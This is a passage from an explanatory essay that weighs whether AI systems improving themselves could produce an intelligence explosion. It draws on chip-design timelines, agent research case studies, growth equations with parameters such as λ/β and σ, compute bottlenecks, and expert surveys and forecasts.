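2. Engineers describe its logic in a language similar to program code.
3. Verification engineers look for mistakes by simulating the chip and testing it against its specification.
4. Layout engineers decide where the components and wires go.
5. A factory makes the first chips, which takes several months for the most advanced kinds.
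6. Engineers test the finished chips and correct the design if they find a serious fault.

The whole process commonly takes two or three years for a complex chip, though Google designed, built and installed its first AI chip in 15 months. Companies such as Nvidia release new AI chips about once a year by working on several generations at once, but each generation still takes longer than a year.

Verification is the largest part of the work, typically taking more than half of a project's time in surveys by the Wilson Research Group for Siemens. Even so, only 14 per cent of the projects in the 2024 survey had a first version good enough for production, down from 32 per cent in 2020. About three quarters of projects finished late.

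Simulation is slow because an ordinary computer has to work out what every part of the new chip would do at every step. A real chip might go through a billion steps a second. If a detailed simulation manages 1,000 steps a second, it needs more than 11 days to cover one second of the chip's operation. Special machines can run a million steps a second, which cuts this to about 17 minutes. Engineers still can't test every possible input, because even a circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has more than any computer could check one by one. They can prove some small parts correct, but usually not a whole chip.

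AI has shortened some of the stages. In 2021 Google researchers reported that a program could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job they said took human engineers months. Other researchers disputed the comparison, but Google has used the method for several generations of its AI chips. AlphaEvolve also simplified a small arithmetic circuit for a future Google chip by removing unnecessary bits, and engineers checked that it still worked correctly.

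Faster layout would shorten a project only slightly. If a project takes 30 months and an AI cuts two months of layout to one day, the project still takes about 28 months. An AI that found more mistakes before manufacturing would help much more, because each new version means waiting several more months for the factory. Finding those mistakes, called verification, is also detailed work on text and code, which language models are increasingly good at. A very capable AI might cut the design time to a few weeks, but it couldn't speed up manufacturing much without redesigning the factory as well.

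### Whole research projects

It is much easier to check whether code runs faster than whether a research result is correct and worth knowing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The outcome was similar when the researchers repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

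Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents succeed, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. But the case studies suggest that agents had become better at carrying out experiments than at deciding which experiments would answer the question. A company could run such agents very quickly and still have to wait for experienced researchers to judge the results. If the agents could also judge results well, most of that delay would disappear.

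Judging by Anthropic's figures, AI's role in research appears to have grown quickly. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. It also rates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning Claude does the work under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which outsiders cannot easily check.

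Anthropic also says it has found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress that it can attribute to AI. This is compatible with the other figures, because if an AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The remaining work may also include the slowest parts, such as waiting for large training runs. However, the finding covers only progress so far, and AI's share of the work grew so much in six months that it could soon be much larger.

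The argument that redesign is slow is therefore strongest for chips, full-size training runs and research that needs expert judgement. It is weak for code with a reliable automatic test, where an AI can already go through many rounds of changes in a day. A human-level AI would probably make its first improvements in such code, possibly within days. How much more capable these would make it is less certain, because the easiest improvements run out and the systems its developers already used would be finding some of the rest.

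### Gains that need no redesign

Some improvements need neither redesign nor more reading. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model solved far more competition problems when set to reason at length. A user can change that setting in a moment and pays only for the extra computing. Running more copies can also help, as it did when copies of Claude Opus 5 searched the web as a team.

The owners of a human-level AI could use both methods on the first day if they had enough chips. This counts against the sceptic's claim that every real gain in ability needs redesign, since a model that solves most of a set of problems is more capable in practice than one that fails at most of them. The sceptic could reply that the AI learned to use extra time well through earlier training, which was a redesign. But once the AI has that ability, its owners can improve its results by giving it more time, without redesigning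 anything, until extra time stops helping.

Copies can also shorten redesign itself. Fan and colleagues' eight sessions, at up to three hours each, would take about a day if run one after another. They all began from the same weights, so eight copies could have finished them in three hours. With enough chips, 800 parallel sessions would have taken no longer and might well have found a better edit. Extra copies would not help, though, if each edit depended on the one before.

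## Growth models and expert surveys on the speed of improvement

To forecast how capable an AI will be a year after it reaches human level, someone has to estimate how much each improvement helps with the next one. Forecasters usually do this with growth equations. Tomasik sets out a simple pair, in which I is the intelligence of AI systems and t is time:

- While people design the systems, dI/dt = c. Intelligence rises by the same amount every year, because the designers' ability stays about the same.
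- Once the systems design themselves, dI/dt = kI. More intelligent systems improve faster, so intelligence grows exponentially.

Tomasik doubts this contrast. People already understand the AI programs they write, so he sees nothing special about the point at which a machine can understand its own. Improving something much less intelligent than yourself is also usually easier, and that is what people had been doing when he wrote. He compares AI to a company that catches up by copying the market leader. Once the company is in front, it has nobody to copy, and its progress may slow.

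The constants matter too. Suppose intelligence starts at 1, people can add 0.5 a year, and machines can improve themselves at a rate of 10 per cent a year. The self-improving machines would take almost 27 years to overtake machines improved by people.

The second equation also assumes that doubling intelligence doubles the rate of improvement. Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, replies that computers made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up the improvement of chips, because chips became harder to design. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes a similar point about chess, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns. If the rate of improvement rose only with the logarithm of intelligence, intelligence would grow roughly as T log T. It would be 2.3 times as high after 200 years as after 100, barely more than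 the doubling that steady progress would give. So feedback alone doesn't guarantee an explosion, although the statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

### A model that lets problems get harder

Economists have a more flexible equation, based on Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI software. In a common form, it is:

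growth rate of S = a · E^λ · S^(−β)

- *S* is the quality of the software, usually measured as efficiency. If a new training method needs half as much computing to reach the same ability, S has doubled.
- *E* is research effort.
- *a* is a constant that sets the overall speed.
- *λ* (lambda) is how strongly progress responds to effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, it raises the rate only 1.4 times, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work.
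- *β* (beta) is how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of quality halves the growth rate that the same effort produces.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. If doubling software efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, E rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so progress accelerates only if λ/β is above 1.

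The table gives three examples, assuming that the first doubling of quality takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as good.

| λ | β | λ/β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 17 months | 23 years | 75 years |

With λ/β at 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than three and a half years. That can't happen, so anyone who uses the model this way has to add a limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, stresses the generation time, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Growth can't become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time falls rapidly towards zero. In the example, the twentieth doubling would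 take only 12 hours, during which the AI would have to think of the improvements, train a new version and test it. If training still took weeks, progress would fall behind the equation's predictions long before the twentieth doubling.

Ord also points out that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite. For example, successive doublings might take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth doubling taking 12/n months. Each doubling is faster than the last, but the total time grows without limit.

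### Estimates of λ/β

When progress has been fairly steady, λ/β is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has tripled every year, and that research effort has also tripled, because AI companies have been adding researchers and chips at about that pace. This puts λ/β at 1, on the dividing line.

The other efficiency estimates they list range from a gain of 1.5 times a year, for the pretraining of small models, to 10 times a year, for all stages of training together. If effort triples, λ/β is about 0.4 for the lowest estimate and 2.1 for the highest. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They thought that full automation of AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress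 into one, but probably not more than ten.

Nobody measures software quality directly. Researchers usually calculate how much of a model's improvement its extra computing would explain, and attribute the rest to better software. But some software improvements work much better in very large models, so part of the gain attributed to software is due to the growth in computing. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the amount of training computing limits how much better algorithms can help. Beyond that limit, further improvements in the algorithms would not make the AI more capable until its developers got more chips.

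### When there aren't enough chips for experiments

The equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but AI research needs thinking labour (L) and also computing for experiments (K). One simple way to combine them is:

effort = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

When L and K are both 1, effort is 1. If L rises to 10 and K stays at 1, effort rises to 1.82. If L rises to 100, effort rises to 1.98, and more thinking can't raise it past 2. If K also rises to 10 while L is 100, effort rises to about 18.

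Other formulas give very different results. In economics, the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows research effort when K stays at 1.

| σ | Formula for effort | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the smaller of K and L | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L) | 1.82 | 1.98 |
| 1 | √(K × L) | 3.2 | 10 |
| Infinite | (K + L) ÷ 2 | 5.5 | 50.5 |

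If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps effort, so extra thinking can't keep progress accelerating, even if λ/β is well above 1.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a more favourable assumption in a model of technology in general. It sets σ at 1 and gives thinking labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of American spending on research and development. With that weight, 100 times as much thinking produces about 25 times the effort, compared with less than twice under the harmonic formula above. It is hard to check which formula is right, because no company has ever had 100 times as much research talent for the same number of chips.

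Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and labour, from how AI companies' use of the two changed with their relative prices. In their baseline model, computing and labour are strong substitutes, so extra thinking could make up for a shortage of chips. In their alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models, they estimate σ at about zero, so extra thinking could do little to make up for the shortage.

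A company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many experiments of a given size. But if each experiment now has to be ten times as large to be informative about the newest models, the company can run no more than before. Whitfill and Wu say that their data are limited, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. How much researchers can learn from small experiments probably matters more than any statistical detail.

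Later work has mostly looked at other bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines the case where AI can do only some research tasks and people must do the rest. In its model, greater efficiency lets AI do more work per chip on tasks it can already do, while greater capability also lets it take over some tasks that had needed people. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so it doesn't settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

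More chips would relieve the shortage. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, designs better chips, or builds more chips with the help of robots. The last two raise K, but only after a delay, because they depend on factories. Companies can also buy chips with the money they earn from AI, which World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes as another source of feedback. Better software, such as a more efficient training method, can also stretch the existing supply by reducing the computation each experiment needs.

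### Reading and faster thinking in the model

An AI that thinks faster or runs as more copies supplies more hours of research labour, and one that has read more may achieve more in each hour. Greater speed, more copies and wider reading therefore all raise L, but none of them by itself increases the number of chips.

Suppose an AI already supplies ten units of thinking, and reading the internet doubles the value of its work, so that L rises from 10 to 20. In the harmonic formula with K at 1, effort rises by only about 5 per cent. If the reading instead taught the AI to avoid half of its experiments because the results were already published, it would get twice as much from its chips. If we treat this as a K of 2 and leave L at 10, effort rises by 83 per cent. When chips are scarce, records of experiments that other people have already run may therefore be the most valuable thing for the AI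 to read.

If chips are plentiful and AI does all the research, reading could help a lot. With λ at 1, a lasting doubling of the AI's research effort at every level of software quality would halve all the times in the first table. Ten software doublings would then take about 20 months when λ/β is 2, and about 37 years when it is 0.67. But reading wouldn't change λ/β unless it also made later improvements easier to find or extra effort more productive. So it would speed up progress but wouldn't determine whether progress accelerated. The same is true of faster thinking, which fits Hanson's argument that it brings a single jump.

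A forecaster who expects reading to carry an AI far beyond human level in a few weeks must therefore also assume that the AI will do nearly all the research itself, that its new ideas will need few large experiments, and that the gains will come faster than the problems get harder.

### How strong the feedback is now

People still do a good deal of AI research, so better software doesn't yet raise research effort in proportion. Cunningham and colleagues take account of this by multiplying three quantities:

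1. The return to research, which is λ/β. They put it at 1.
2. How much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.
3. How much more capable AI becomes when software becomes more efficient.

Progress can sustain its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1. The analysis measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. On past data, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. From this, the analysis calculates that each extra point would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent to reach that threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

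The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI was not clearly making engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very probably too high, and engineering is only part of research. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

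On these figures, a 10 per cent gain in efficiency would eventually lead to a further gain of about 5.5 per cent, then about 3 per cent, and so on. The gains would compound to about 24 per cent and then stop, so the feedback would more than double the original improvement without starting a runaway process.

However, the result is sensitive to the return to research. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7, so the 9 per cent figure would be high enough. This scenario combines the most favourable estimate of software progress with a productivity figure that is probably too high, so the original conclusion is more likely to be right. But that conclusion isn't a secure basis for ruling out acceleration in the next few years.

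The average over 16 points may also understate what the newest models add. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's ratings of how much research Claude leads have also risen sharply. If each new point adds more than the last, the feedback could pass the threshold even though the average is still below it.

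Passing the threshold might also bring only a short burst of progress. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half of the training compute, Amdahl's law limits the gain to a doubling of efficiency. Some methods are also close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first on tasks whose results are easy to test, such as programming and mathematics. An AI could become far better than people at improving algorithms but gain much less at work that is hard to check. It would then be superhuman in a narrow range of abilities, like a chess program, though those abilities would be far more useful than playing chess.

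The writer and technologist Ramez Naam has long argued that machines improving machines would be less of a break with the past than it sounds. His reason, according to Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines*, is that people already use their latest technology to design the next generation. This is a good answer to Good's claim that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, because such feedback has long existed without causing one. It is less convincing once AI development needs few people, since the number of available researchers would no longer limit the process in the same way.

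### A broader case against an explosion

Some philosophers reject the idea of an intelligence explosion without relying on any particular estimate. They argue that a claim of such extraordinary growth needs unusually strong evidence, and that there are several reasons to doubt it. Good ideas get harder to find, and one slow part of a process can hold up the rest. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady improvements in performance.

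The growth models already allow for these serious objections. β represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and a low σ represents a bottleneck. Whether these effects stop acceleration depends on their size. Steady gains don't rule out acceleration either. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, each tripling of efficiency adds the same 7 points to the capability index, but progress would still accelerate if each point raised research effort by more than 15 per cent.

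A short burst can also matter. With λ/β at 2, the first four doublings take less than three years and make the software 16 times as efficient, even if growth stops there. But the critics are right that anyone who predicts an explosion should give numbers, and the available numbers don't show that one is likely.

### Forecasts in calendar time

Tom Davidson's 2023 model estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them. As *the ai explosion might never happen* reports, his median was 2.9 years, with an 80 per cent chance of it taking between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The period he modelled starts well before AI reaches human level as most people understand it, so his estimate isn't directly comparable with the days or weeks of the reading scenario.

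The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described a much faster change in its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027 and become superintelligent around the end of that year. Most of the gain in those nine months comes from AI systems using a great deal of computing power to do AI research, and reading the internet contributes almost nothing. The group has since revised its dates and model.

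In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, calls the group's modelling some of the best available but says even the group has low confidence in it. He thinks nobody knows how research behaves when there is far more talent than computing, so progress might fizzle out or become extremely fast. This is the same as the uncertainty about σ, and existing data can do little to reduce it because talent has never been so plentiful.

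### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks about high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is far more demanding than human-level AI in the usual sense, because machines that meet it already outperform people.

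AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point, and to estimate the chance that machine intelligence would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty years of that point. In the question, "vastly better" could mean "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". The table gives the median answers. It also gives the total number of respondents in each survey, as listed in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

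| Survey | Respondents | Within two years | Within thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 10% | 60% |

Both surveys took place before ChatGPT came out, so they are mainly of historical interest. Most respondents thought a rapid change was unlikely, even though it could take up to two years and very low cost was one way to qualify.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks that a 10 per cent chance within two years makes no sense, because a machine that does everything better than a person, and works in a completely different way, is unlikely to be only slightly better. His objection is reasonable for most professions, but the question says "all professions", so the answer would be no if machines were only a little ahead in even one. Respondents may also have interpreted "vastly" very differently. A median of 10 per cent could therefore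 reflect doubts about rapid self-improvement, or just a strict reading of the question.

The survey AI Impacts published in September 2026 shows how much wording can matter. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 1,580 respondents, who answered in December 2024, gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years earlier than in the 2023 survey and 17 years earlier than in the 2022 one. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two events sound very similar, and the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

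The sample has weaknesses too. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10 per cent. Leading AI companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. They may know the most about how much AI already helps with research, though they also have a financial interest in AI's success.

People with direct experience don't agree either. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from universities and AI companies, who were divided over whether an intelligence explosion would happen. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by Cybernews, a technology news site. In that poll, 26 per cent said that self-improving AI already existed, and another 35 per cent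 thought it was between three and 25 years away. The poll was small, but the wide split suggests that respondents disagreed about what counts as self-improvement as well as how fast AI would progress.

Some forecasts address the feedback more directly. In an August 2025 pilot study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing would triple in speed by 2029. Effective computing combines the amount of computing with software efficiency. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, gave it 8 per cent. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said in May 2026 that there was a 60 per cent chance of an AI able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. That is a different event, since an AI might build a successor no faster than people could.

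Recent experience is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of cautious forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous 18 months of AI progress. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters had underestimated it even more. Leaders of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic. Todd did the scoring himself and included his own forecasts, which also underestimated progress.

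This record comes from forecasts about systems similar to existing ones. A forecaster who is good at predicting next year's test scores may still have little idea what happens after machines take over AI research. Surveys can show that specialists take the possibility of rapid change seriously and how much their answers depend on the wording of the question, but they can't determine the unknown values of λ/β or σ.
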